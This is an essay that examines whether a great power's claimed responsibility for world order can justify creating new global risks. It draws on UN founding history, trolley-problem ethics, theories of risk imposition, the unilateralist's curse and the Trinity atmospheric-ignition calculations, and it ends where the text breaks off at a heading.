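# Can a great power's responsibility for world order justify creating new global risks?

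## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that a great power is justified in creating new risks for the rest of the world because it is responsible for keeping the world's peace. Great powers are the strongest states in world politics. They often say that they carry a special responsibility for international order, the pattern of rules and restraints that lets states coexist without constant war. Some of their leaders have treated this responsibility as a reason to act in ways that endanger people elsewhere.

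President Franklin Roosevelt put forward a version of this claim in 1942. He told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had a duty to act as the world's policemen after the war, and that all other countries should disarm. Morris recounts in *From ‘Peace by Dictation’ to International Organisation* that Roosevelt conceded this was "peace by dictation" but said its benefits would eventually become clear. A disarmed country would have had no defense if the policemen quarreled or if one of them attacked it. Nobody had asked those countries whether they accepted that danger. Governments and their supporters have since used similar reasoning to defend nuclear tests, nuclear arsenals and the race to build advanced AI.

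### What makes a state a great power

Scholars of international relations do not agree on what a great power is. *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* (Bisley, 2012) describes one school that looks only at material strength. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known theorist, ranked states by population and territory, resources, economic capacity, military strength, political stability and competence. The British scholar Martin Wight also required a great power to have interests that extend across the whole system of states. On either view, whether a state is a great power is a question of fact, and the answer does not imply anything about what the state ought to do or is free to do.

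Hedley Bull (1977) adds rights and duties to the definition of a great power in *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*. He describes great powers as a club whose members are comparable in status and in the front rank of military strength. Other states, and the great powers' own leaders and peoples, must also recognize them as having special rights and duties. Friedmann (2014) notes in *Towards a Genealogy of Great Powers and Responsibility* that Bull therefore withheld the title from Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany, which were strong enough but threatened the basic principles of the order. European governments also long denied recognition to Turkey and Japan on grounds of religion, race or supposed lack of civilization, so recognition shows which states the existing members accept rather than which states behave well.

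Bull counted the management of world affairs by great powers among the five institutions that hold international society together, alongside war, diplomacy, international law and the balance of power. Great powers manage their relations with one another by preserving the general balance, avoiding or controlling crises, and limiting wars. They also use their superior strength to give the rest of the world some central direction, for example by dominating their own regions. Most of these tasks are ways of containing danger. The use of superior strength over weaker states is harder to classify, because a great power can do it for the sake of order or for its own benefit, and the two may look alike from outside.

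The most far-reaching account of what great powers get in return for their responsibility is the managerial view, which Bisley describes and rejects. It holds that great powers have a right to exempt themselves from key norms and laws, and in exchange owe the world an effort to keep order. On this view, smaller states accept the arrangement, sometimes grudgingly, because on the whole it serves them. Bisley argues that the conditions that once made it workable disappeared more than a century ago. Mainstream scholarship comes no closer than this view to claiming that responsibility for order permits a state to create danger, and an exemption earned by keeping order does little to justify an act that makes the world less safe. Wight writes that great powers like to call themselves more restrained than small ones, but that history suggests they want to "monopolize the right to create international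 conflict".

Other writers derive the duty directly from power. Morris cites Inis Claude, who held that others attribute to great powers a duty to look after the world because their strength so largely determines its condition. Robert Jackson added that the states able to do the most harm and the most good are accountable to other states for what they do. As Morris presents them, neither argument gives a state more freedom to put others at risk.

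Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's Political Vision*, draws attention to Bull's distinction between international order, which is order among states, and world order, which is order among mankind as a whole. Bull thought international order contributes to world order, but he did not equate them. A great power might keep states from fighting each other by means that expose a great many people to harm, which would support international order but damage world order.

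### How states share out special responsibilities

A special responsibility is a duty that falls on some states and not others because of their power, role or past conduct. *Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors, examines the idea through case studies of nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. Friedmann takes from the book a definition of such responsibilities as a "differentiated set of obligations, the allocation of which is collectively agreed". Because the allocation must be collectively agreed, a state cannot acquire a special responsibility, or the privileges that come with it, merely by announcing it.

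When neither equal duties nor force will solve a problem, governments agree to assign particular tasks to the states with the means to carry them out. Equal duties require no more of the states best able to act than of the rest, and other states resist a solution imposed by the strong. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for instance, five states may hold nuclear weapons for the time being and must negotiate toward disarmament, while the other members promise never to acquire them.

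States usually reopen such bargains. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialized countries but not for developing ones. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, objecting in part that it exempted China and India. Both governments and their critics accepted that climate change was a problem, but they disagreed about who should carry the burden of addressing it.

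Being responsible usually means meeting a standard that others can hold one to. Friedmann raises the deeper difficulty that great powers have historically set the standards themselves. Friedmann compares them to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the length of the meter, which was both an object that could be measured and the standard for measuring it. If a great power's own conduct defines responsible conduct, that power can hardly be judged irresponsible.

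Consent can also come from the wrong people. Around 2007 and 2008, the European Union invited China to join it in managing development in Africa, although China was an irresponsible power by the Union's own norms. In Friedmann's account, Africa's only role in the scheme was to be managed. An agreement between two powerful actors about their responsibilities has some value, but it does not amount to consent from the people who will live with the results.

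### The bargain behind the United Nations

The planning of the United Nations is the clearest case of states granting duties and privileges together. At the Tehran conference in November 1943, Roosevelt still favored a three-tier body. All members would meet to discuss and advise, a committee of ten would make recommendations, and a separate group of the four policemen could settle disputes, by force if necessary. State Department officials thought this plan put too much authority at the top. Roosevelt's adviser Sumner Welles had long thought that the policemen plan ignored the pride and legitimate responsibilities of smaller states.

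Morris shows that the American plan had changed by the Dumbarton Oaks conference of August 1944. It now proposed an assembly of all members and a council of eleven. The four powers would have permanent seats on the council, as would France once it had a settled government, and elected members would fill the rest. The planners had dropped the idea of disarming everyone else and now thought that all peace-loving states should keep forces adequate to help prevent war. Morris interprets the shift as the planners coming to believe that great-power leadership needed the assent of other states as well as superior strength.

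The change had limits. At least in the early years of planning, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union saw nothing awkward in appointing themselves. They then added China and France, which both lacked the material strength of a great power at the time, because each had a sponsor among the three and the other two gave way.

Other governments joined the discussion when the founding conference opened in San Francisco on April 25, 1945. The Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led a group of states that tried and failed to restrict the veto, the power of each permanent member to block decisions of the new Security Council. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, an American delegate, tore up a draft of the charter to make a point. As Bisley explains, the United States Senate would have rejected the treaty without the veto, as it had rejected the League of Nations. The founders gave the powerful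 states special rights in return for certain responsibilities, partly because those states would not otherwise have joined.

Article 24 of the United Nations Charter gives primary responsibility for peace and security to the Security Council, which acts for all the members, rather than to each great power separately. In that trade, the permanent members received their seats and the veto. A veto can shield a state from Council action, which in practice is a large protection, but it does not make what the state has done lawful. The delegates also finished their work in June 1945, about three weeks before the first atomic test, so the smaller states did not agree at San Francisco to live with nuclear weapons.

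### Requiring, permitting and forbidding

A "responsibility" can require, permit or forbid an action. For example, a fire crew's responsibility requires them to answer an alarm and permits them to break down a stranger's door, which would otherwise be a crime. It also forbids them to start fires themselves or leave the station empty for an evening.

A great power's responsibility might likewise require it to help a state under attack, permit it to do something that would normally be wrong, or forbid it to use its strength recklessly. The claim about new risks depends on the permission. Evidence that a great power has a duty to keep the peace does not establish this permission, because the duty leaves open which means are allowed and may rule out the act a government wants to defend.

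Public speakers shift between these meanings, often within a few sentences. Winston Churchill used all three when he reported to the House of Commons on the Yalta conference of 1945, in a passage that Morris quotes. He began with a requirement, that the "chief burden" of maintaining peace would fall on the great powers. He then treated this burden as a reason for latitude, saying that the new organization must not compromise the great powers' unity or their ability to act at short notice. He ended with a prohibition, that the organization could not rest on a dictatorship of the great powers, whose duty was "to serve the world and not to rule it".

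An older example shows how consent can become a formality. Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, recommended treating the smaller states with early respect. *Great Power Management* (Astrov, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he explained that this would let the great powers keep control while obtaining "a sort of sanction" from the others for what they were "determined at all events to do". The smaller states would be giving permission after the decision had been made, and they could not easily refuse.

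Bull came to doubt whether the leading states of the time deserved the role. In a 1980 article, "The Great Irresponsibles?", he asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union still did what great powers are supposed to do. Hoffmann (1986) summarizes his charges in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*. Both countries were absorbed in domestic affairs and depended too little on the world economy. The United States habitually preached its own vision to others. Both also instinctively believed that virtuous intentions could remove the threat posed by superior power.

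That last charge bears directly on the claim. A government that means well may be less likely to do harm, but its neighbors cannot inspect its motives, and accidents can happen whatever those motives are. Three years later Bull warned that states are "rightly suspected when they purport to act on behalf of the international community". He still thought that, without a world authority, states would sometimes have to act for the common good, but that they should first seek as wide a consensus as possible.

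Bull reached his verdict in 1980, as détente was collapsing, and Humphreys stresses that Bull's judgments in *The Anarchical Society* concerned the world of that time and are open to revision. So Bull's 1980 article cannot settle whether today's great powers are responsible. It does establish that a state can hold the role of great power and fail in it. If so, a government cannot defend a dangerous act just by pointing to its rank.

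### Old dangers and new ones

To impose a risk is to act in a way that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who takes a truck of explosives through a crowded town imposes a risk on the residents even if the truck arrives safely. Philosophers disagree about when imposing a risk wrongs the people exposed to it.

Non-participants are the states and peoples who bear a risk without taking part in the activity or the decision that creates it, such as islanders downwind of another country's nuclear test. If an ally asks a great power to station weapons on its territory, the ally's government is a participant, but the ally's neighbors may be non-participants.

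An inherited danger is one that already exists and that its present holder cannot remove at once. For example, a president who takes office in a nuclear-armed state may inherit thousands of warheads that cannot be dismantled on the first day. A new danger is one that would not exist, or would not exist yet, unless someone chose to create it. The decision to develop the first hydrogen bomb created a new danger. A danger is also new if a state brings it forward by some years, even if a rival would have produced it eventually.

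A policy can manage an existing danger and create a new one at the same time. A government that replaces old missiles with more accurate ones is maintaining an inherited arsenal and may also be adding a new danger to it. Separating the two requires a baseline, which is the situation the policy is compared with. Almost any nuclear policy looks dangerous compared with a world without nuclear weapons, but the same policy may seem to reduce risk compared with a world in which only an enemy has them. Governments that create dangers usually choose the second baseline, and whether that choice is justified depends on what the rival would actually have done.

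Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that would change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. An example would be systems that could do most of the work of scientists and engineers, including designing better AI. A state that hurries to build such systems before their makers know how to control them would create a new danger, or bring one about sooner, and most of the people exposed to it would live in other countries.

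## The argument from duty to permission, step by step

When a government defends a dangerous act by pointing to its special responsibility, it relies on an argument that leaders seldom spell out. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A great power must maintain international order.
2. In the present situation, it cannot do so without an act that puts people elsewhere at risk.
3. Whoever must reach an end may use the means that the end requires.
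4. So the great power may carry out the act and impose the risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The first is the easiest to accept, because great powers have some duty to keep the peace, even if the Charter assigns that task first to the Security Council. But "must" needs a modest reading. If it means that the state has to succeed whatever the consequences, the premise already contains the permission that the argument is supposed to prove.

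The second premise is that the act would help to keep order and that nothing safer would do the same. Both are factual claims that outsiders find hard to check, because the government that wants to act usually holds most of the evidence. The third premise, which may be called the means principle, turns the duty into a permission. It is a general claim about duties, so one can test it on cases involving people who have nothing to do with world politics.

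### Why a duty seems to bring its means with it

Madison gave a classic statement of the means principle in *Federalist, no. 44*, published in January 1788 during the debate over the United States Constitution. He was defending the clause that lets Congress pass all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. He considered it indisputable, in law and in reason, that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised". Without such a power, he wrote, the whole Constitution would be a dead letter. He argued that the drafters could not have listed all the permitted means, since the right means change with circumstances. A list of forbidden means would have been worse, he thought, because readers would have taken every omission as a grant of authority.

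On this reasoning, a great power's duty would be empty if it had no permitted means of fulfilling it. For example, other states might expect it to deter an attack on a weak neighbor but condemn every deployment, alliance or threat that could do so. Almost everything a state does for its security also carries some risk for others, so a ban on all such risk would keep the great power from fulfilling its duty.

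This is the strongest support for the means principle, but it shows only that a real duty must leave at least some means open. It does not show that the last remaining means is permissible, because the duty may give way instead. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, used the example of a parent whose children are starving. Few duties to help are stricter, yet the parent may not commit murder to get them food. We would not say that a parent who refuses to kill has neglected a duty, because the duty to feed one's children never extended that far.

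Madison's version of the principle also had limits. Laws had to be proper as well as necessary. If Congress misused the clause, he wrote, the executive and the courts could withhold their support and, in the last resort, voters could elect new representatives. People in other countries cannot vote out a great power's government, and they did not grant it the general power from which it infers the particular one.

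### Ambulances and controlled burns

An ambulance driver who runs a red light out of duty imposes a risk on everyone at the crossing. The driver's permission to do so comes from the law rather than from the duty itself, so the case supports the means principle less than it seems to. New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law lets an ambulance on an emergency call pass a red light, but the driver must first slow down as far as safety requires, and must use the siren and warning lights. The driver also remains liable for reckless disregard of other people's safety. If the law made no exception for ambulances, the driver's duty would ordinarily be to reach the patient as fast as the traffic rules allowed. The legislature weighed the patient's need against the danger to others in advance so that drivers do not have to do so at each junction.

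Firefighters are a closer parallel, because they sometimes create a danger on purpose. In a controlled burn, a crew lights a fire in mild weather to clear brush that would feed a much larger fire later. The crew normally works from a written plan that sets limits on wind and dryness and specifies how many people and engines must stand by. Such burns sometimes go wrong anyway. In April 2022 the United States Forest Service lost control of one in northern New Mexico. That fire merged with another that had grown out of an earlier burn by the same agency, and together they covered more than 340,000 acres. The Forest Service then stopped its controlled burns nationwide for 90 days to review its practices, and Congress created a program to compensate people for their losses.

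The people who ran the New Mexico burns had rules, training and a sound purpose, but failed to predict what the fires would do. A great power that creates a danger for the sake of order may have a sound purpose but no such rules. It often makes the plan, assesses the risk and carries out the action itself, and no outside body can impose anything like the 90-day stop on burning. So the comparison with emergency services supports a great power's claim only to the extent that rules like a traffic code or a burn plan govern its actions.

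### The lesser evil

A lesser-evil justification allows a harmful act because it prevents a much greater harm. For example, most people would forgive a passerby who carefully drove through a red light at three in the morning to take a bleeding stranger to a hospital, even if the driver had no legal exemption. The justification succeeds only if the greater harm is serious and likely, the act would probably prevent it, and there is no less harmful alternative.

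A great power that turns to this defense is no longer arguing from its special responsibility. The passerby has no special responsibility for the stranger and does not need one. A small state could use a lesser-evil justification as well as a large one if the facts support it, and high rank cannot make up for facts that don't. A great power may be able to prevent more harm because it has better intelligence or more ships, but that advantage comes from its means rather than its rank.

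A necessity defense can excuse an act afterward without authorizing it beforehand. Israel's General Security Service used what its directives called moderate physical pressure on suspects, arguing that it was immediately necessary to save lives. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel held that the service had no authority to use the disputed methods. As the International Crimes Database explains in *Judgment Concerning the Legality of the GSS' Interrogation Methods*, an individual investigator might still plead necessity at a criminal trial, but necessity could not authorize the methods in advance. An official who must justify an act afterward bears the risk of having judged wrongly, whereas a standing permission shifts most of that risk to the people subjected to the act.

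Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a nearly pure case of the means principle in *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). Parliament had allowed the armed forces to shoot down hijacked airliners that attackers intended to use as weapons. Defenders of the law could say that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground and might have no other means of doing so. The court answered that a state may meet its duty to protect only by means that the constitution allows, and that killing innocent passengers was not one of them. It also rejected the idea that passengers agree to be shot down if their plane is hijacked, calling it an "unrealistic fiction", and noted that officials would sometimes have to decide with incomplete or incorrect information.

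The judges found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate the right to life, because the attackers had created the danger and could end it by giving up. Although the means was acceptable, the judges struck down that part of the law too, because the federal parliament had no power to authorize it.

Neither ruling settles what states may do to foreigners. Both concern grave harm to particular people, which is different from a small chance of harm spread over millions. If courts treated every such chance like the airliner case, they would have to ground ordinary flights too.

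### Redirecting a threat and creating one

For nearly sixty years, philosophers have argued about when one may harm some people to save more, mostly using the example of a runaway tram. In Foot's original case, the driver can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one, and Foot thought the driver should do so. She then described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. She thought the hospital may not make the gas. In both cases the choice is between five deaths and one, and nobody wants the one person to die.

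Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, and so should injure as few people as possible. The hospital can avoid injuring anyone, but would then fail to help the five. Foot applied the same reasoning to blackmail. If a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless we torture one, we may refuse, because our duty not to inflict injury is stricter than our duty to stop others from inflicting it. Governments racing to build advanced AI need to answer this argument when they say that a rival will build it anyway.

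Foot left open whether the stricter duty still takes priority when a great many lives are at stake, which is the situation great powers say they are in.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a gap in this account. She imagined a passerby who can throw a switch to turn the trolley from the five onto the one. Doing nothing would let the five die, but turning the trolley would kill the one, so on Foot's view it should be wrong to turn it. Thomson thought that throwing the switch was permissible. She proposed a "distributive exemption" that permits redirecting an existing threat from more people to fewer, but not creating a new threat.

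Thomson varied the hospital case to isolate the point. If lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting toward five patients, we may deflect them toward one. But if a ceiling is about to fall on the five, and the pump that would hold it up would release lethal fumes into the one patient's room, we may not switch on the pump. The drifting fumes were going to harm somebody anyway, whereas the pump's fumes would exist only because we made them.

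An earlier pair of Thomson's cases, from 1976, applies the distinction to a situation closer to world politics. In Barnwell's account, a bomb is heading for New York and can only be deflected onto Worcester, a smaller city in Massachusetts. President Harry deflects it. President Irving, who can't deflect the bomb, drops an American one on Worcester to destroy the incoming bomb with the blast. People typically accept what Harry does and condemn what Irving does, although Worcester is destroyed in both cases.

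Thomson limited the exemption further. One may not redirect a threat by means that violate someone's rights, such as pushing a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. She also thought that someone who caused the emergency has no extra freedom in responding to it. In one of her cases, a surgeon has poisoned five patients, who will die without new organs. He may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them, even though he will otherwise have killed five people. A government that armed both sides of a regional conflict and then proposes taking a drastic risk to prevent the war is in a position much like the surgeon's.

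The distinction between redirecting and creating a danger does not exactly match the distinction between inherited and new dangers. A state can redirect an inherited danger onto people it never threatened before, and for them it is new. A state that inherits a danger can also still be blamed for keeping it going. *Flaws in the Greatest Good for the Greatest Number*, published by Econlib, quotes a principle against bringing harm on someone "by originating or sustaining the sequence which brings the harm", and a government that maintains a dangerous system for decades is surely sustaining the danger.

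### Whether a special role widens the choice of means

The trolley driver has a special responsibility for the trolley that a passerby lacks. Thomson thought it right to feel this difference, but still concluded that a person may deflect the threat, "whoever you may be". If a stranger has the same permission as the driver, that permission cannot come from the driver's role.

Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, considers the suggestion that drivers may turn trolleys because driving is their duty, but may not topple people or set off bombs because doing those things is not. Kamm replies that if the driver could save the five by toppling a rock or setting off a harmless bomb, he would have to do it, although he has no special responsibility for rocks or bombs. One must know whether an act is permissible before one can say that the driver has a duty to do it. The means principle gets this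 order wrong by deriving the permission from the duty.

Kamm also thinks the driver is permitted to do less than Foot and Thomson supposed. Even though the driver will otherwise run down five people, the driver may not stop the trolley with a bomb if a fragment will kill a bystander. These judgments are about imagined cases, and people who do not share them will not accept a theory built on them. But a defender of the means principle has to reject nearly all of these judgments.

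### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson withdrew her claim that a passerby may turn the trolley. In her new case, as Kamm describes it, a switch can send the trolley toward either a workman or the passerby. Thomson argued that someone who can do a good deed by accepting a harm himself may not make another person suffer it instead. Morality does not require the passerby to die for the five, but if he is unwilling to, he must let them die. He cannot decently impose on the workman a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself, even when the switch can only send the trolley toward the workman.

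Her second argument was that the workman has not consented, and he would be within his rights to refuse to give his life for five strangers. On these grounds, she came to think that only the driver, who would otherwise kill the five, may turn the trolley. A great power that did not create the danger it wants to protect others from is more like the passerby than the driver, so on her later view it would not be permitted even to redirect the danger onto someone else.

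Kamm accepts neither argument. We may sometimes draft other people into an army without having to volunteer ourselves, and a witness may give evidence that convicts someone without having to testify against himself. We may also put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it toward one other person. In each case, someone may impose a loss that he would not have to accept voluntarily. Kamm thinks impartiality does require anyone who imposes a loss on another for the sake of the five to grant that others could impose it on him for the same reason. She adds that the workman may resist, even by sending the trolley back.

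Both conditions would be demanding for a great power. It would have to concede that other states could endanger its own citizens on the same reasoning, and that the countries it endangers may lawfully, or at least rightly, try to stop it. The first concession is incompatible with the managerial view, on which great powers earn exemptions that other states do not have. In her earlier work, when Thomson still believed that the passerby may turn the trolley, she thought that he wrongs the workman by doing so. On that view, a state that rightly imposes a loss would still owe something to the people who suffer it.

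### The reply that only total risk matters

Act consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best results, would find most of these distinctions irrelevant. It makes no difference to someone in the path of a bomb whether a president deflected it or launched it. Suppose the world faces a 10 percent chance of some catastrophe, and a new weapon would cut this to 5 percent but add a separate 2 percent chance of disaster through accidents. The total chance of at least one disaster would fall to about 7 percent. A government that refuses to build the weapon, to avoid creating the 2 percent risk itself, leaves everyone in greater danger.

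This objection is serious and gets stronger as the stakes rise, but it does not make the original argument work. For a consequentialist, the permission comes from the total risk, not from a great power's special responsibility, so any state with a good enough estimate of that risk could act on it, including the great power's enemies.

The figures are also the argument's weak point. Nobody knows the chance of a future war to within a few percentage points, and the net gain in the example is only three. If accidents were three times as likely as officials thought, the weapon would make the world more dangerous. There is usually some record by which to judge the old danger, but the only forecasts of the new one come from people who want to go ahead. So even a consequentialist has a practical reason to treat creating a danger differently from managing one. The total also doesn't show whether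 the 2 percent risk falls on the people the weapon protects or on somebody else.

Solar geoengineering might well reduce the existing danger of global warming, but it could also create new dangers. The usual proposal is to spray sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Among other risks, this could change rainfall and leave some countries drier than they would have been. Because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, the masked warming would return very quickly if the spraying stopped abruptly.

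A consequentialist would compare total harm with and without the particles and might approve. The spraying looks like the pump in Thomson's 1985 account, which holds up the ceiling but gives off fumes, because the particles are something new in the air. The comparison is inexact, since nearly everyone the spraying might harm is also in danger from warming. For a country that loses some rain but escapes worse heat, the program may change the form of a threat that was coming anyway, while its neighbor might lose the rain and gain little. Spraying also looks much better compared with unchecked warming than with rapid cuts in emissions, and a large emitter that had declined to make those cuts could hardly claim that it had no alternative.

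### When one person may impose a risk on another

The deaths in the trolley cases are certain, but governments mostly make decisions with uncertain outcomes. Several philosophers have asked what makes it acceptable to expose someone to a risk of harm.

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick begins with individual rights and asks how likely an act must be to violate them before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive. If no chance counts until harm occurs, a person could play Russian roulette on a stranger and do no wrong whenever the chamber was empty. Nozick considers banning risky acts, allowing them if the actor compensates those harmed, and allowing them if the actor compensates everyone exposed. He thinks payment afterward is often not enough. If anyone could commit assault as long as they compensated the victim, people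 would live in fear, and those who were afraid but never attacked would receive nothing. Payment afterward also lets the actor keep nearly all the gain, whereas someone who could refuse in advance might have bargained for a better price.

Compensation works best for modest losses, and nobody can compensate the dead. If an act might destroy a large part of the world, a promise to pay is worth little, because the disaster could wipe out both the payer and the people to be paid.

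The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he allows an exception when the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but all of them benefit from being able to drive. Ambulances easily meet this condition, because the pedestrians they endanger may need one themselves. Islanders downwind of a foreign weapons test, by contrast, impose no comparable risk in return and may get nothing they want from the test.

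A great power can answer that the relevant system is international security as a whole, and that the islanders benefit from it like everyone else. Hansson's criterion is vulnerable to this reply because the result depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system and on who judges whether it is fair. If the great power both draws the boundaries and judges the fairness, it will almost always find the exchange fair.

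Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and their objections are not added together, so small benefits to millions cannot outweigh one person's death. This protects minorities well but makes risk difficult to handle. Plane crashes occasionally kill people on the ground who never fly. If we consider only how terrible this is for the person killed, it is hard to see how any principle that allows flying could escape reasonable rejection.

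Johann Frick answers in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. He imagines a million children whom a virus will certainly kill unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick defends the second because it gives every child, considered separately, better prospects.

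But about a thousand children will then die, and on this view none of them has a complaint. If their names had been known at the start, the vaccine would have been unacceptable. Critics think that not knowing the victims' names should not matter so much, and a government might even have a motive not to find out who would be hurt. Frick's condition is still demanding for great powers, because the gamble has to be good for each person exposed. A policy that slightly worsens one population's prospects to improve another's does not meet this condition.

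These writers disagree about a great deal, but none of them makes the permission depend on the rank of whoever imposes the risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a government has only good intentions, has considered all this, and concludes that a risky act would benefit the world. It still has reason to doubt its conclusion if other governments could have done the same thing and chose not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member, acting alone, can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best, but each makes honest errors in estimating the step's value. If each follows its own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

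If a step is harmful and each of N actors independently has a chance p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This holds even if no actor is selfish, reckless or unusually bad at judging. With five actors and a 10 percent chance of error each, the probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 percent. With twenty actors, it is about 88 percent.

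In one of the paper's examples, twenty technologically advanced countries can each attempt solar geoengineering by spraying sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and sprays, which lowers the temperature of the whole planet. A historical example is the introduction of European rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting.

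The formula assumes that the actors err independently. Governments often read the same intelligence and share the same theories, so when one is wrong the others may be too. In that case, the chance that at least one of five actors acts is between 10 and 41 percent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because discussion among them would not correct a mistake they all share.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information or raise their standard of proof. The fact that others have held back is evidence about the risk. In one version of the model, where the action's true value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two possible actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it reaches 1.

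The actors can also agree on who decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the work, considers a rule that only the tallest member of the group may decide. In the model, this arbitrary rule does nearly as well as the statistical adjustment, because it leaves one judge instead of five. A rule that only the strongest state decides would have the same effect, which a defender of great-power management might cite in its favour. But the paper points out that such a rule does not protect against the chosen member's own errors and biases, and that the other members are unlikely to accept it. The rule also fails if there are several great powers and each thinks it alone is entitled to decide.

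A majority vote corrects for individual error better, but it raises the question of who should vote. A vote among the states able to act excludes the people the act would affect. It also excludes states that could have developed the capacity but decided that doing so was a bad idea, so the result favors those who liked the idea from the start. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which four of five countries agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see an argument for excluding the fifth country, but they do not settle who should vote.

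One objection to the whole proposal is that much of history's progress has come from people who ignored the majority, and a strict rule of conformity might have required Galileo to keep quiet. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection, and Bostrom and his co-authors themselves call the implication embarrassing. They suggest that past societies may have had too much conformity for other reasons, or that humanity may have been lucky. The stakes also differ, since others could test and discard a mistaken theory about the planets but cannot undo a mistake that kills a large number of people.

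The curse can also produce too much caution. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member decides, so one permanent member of the Security Council can veto a measure that the other four think would make the world safer. The model therefore gives a great power a reason to doubt its own judgment when it alone wants to act or alone wants to block action, but it does not prove that inaction is always best.

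### Five questions for every case

These arguments give a great power no general permission to create risks, but they do not rule out every risky act. The relevant facts fall under five questions. The answers do not add up to a score, and a good answer to one question may not make up for a bad answer to another. For instance, a large reduction in total risk does not by itself excuse imposing the remaining risk on people who were never asked.

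1. Was there a safer way? The alternatives include waiting, negotiating and doing less, and it matters whether officials examined them before they decided or only thought of them afterward.
2. Is the risk lower than it would otherwise have been? An answer needs a baseline, which means saying what rivals would probably have done and on what evidence.
3. Who bears the risk, and who gains from it? An act that protects the people it endangers is easier to defend than one that endangers islanders to protect a distant capital.
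4. Who agreed? Agreement counts for most when it comes beforehand from the people exposed, and when they know what they are accepting and are able to refuse. The consent of an ally, or of the state's own officials, is a poor substitute.
5. Who can stop the act, and who pays if it goes wrong? A state that others can halt, and that has to compensate the people it harms, has a reason to be careful that does not depend on its good intentions.

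## The first atomic test and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to study how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. An atomic bomb releases energy through fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Teller worried about fusion, the joining of light nuclei, because the nitrogen in air can in principle fuse. If the first reactions heated the surrounding air enough to start more, the burning would spread around the planet.

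Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains an interview with Hans Bethe, who attended the meeting and later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, called igniting the atmosphere a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely" and, by his account, soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

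Teller later put Emil Konopinski to work on the problem at Los Alamos, and in August 1946 Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the results as report LA-602. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to a pocket of very hot air with the rate at which the electrons in it lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made a fire more likely. For example, they assumed that all the energy from each reaction would stay where it was released.

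Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only a small multiple of the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken bombs far larger than any then planned. In a fireball that size, radiation would also carry away more of the hot electrons' energy by bouncing off them, an effect called Compton scattering. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' summary that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". At the end of the report, which came after the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

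### Compton's figure

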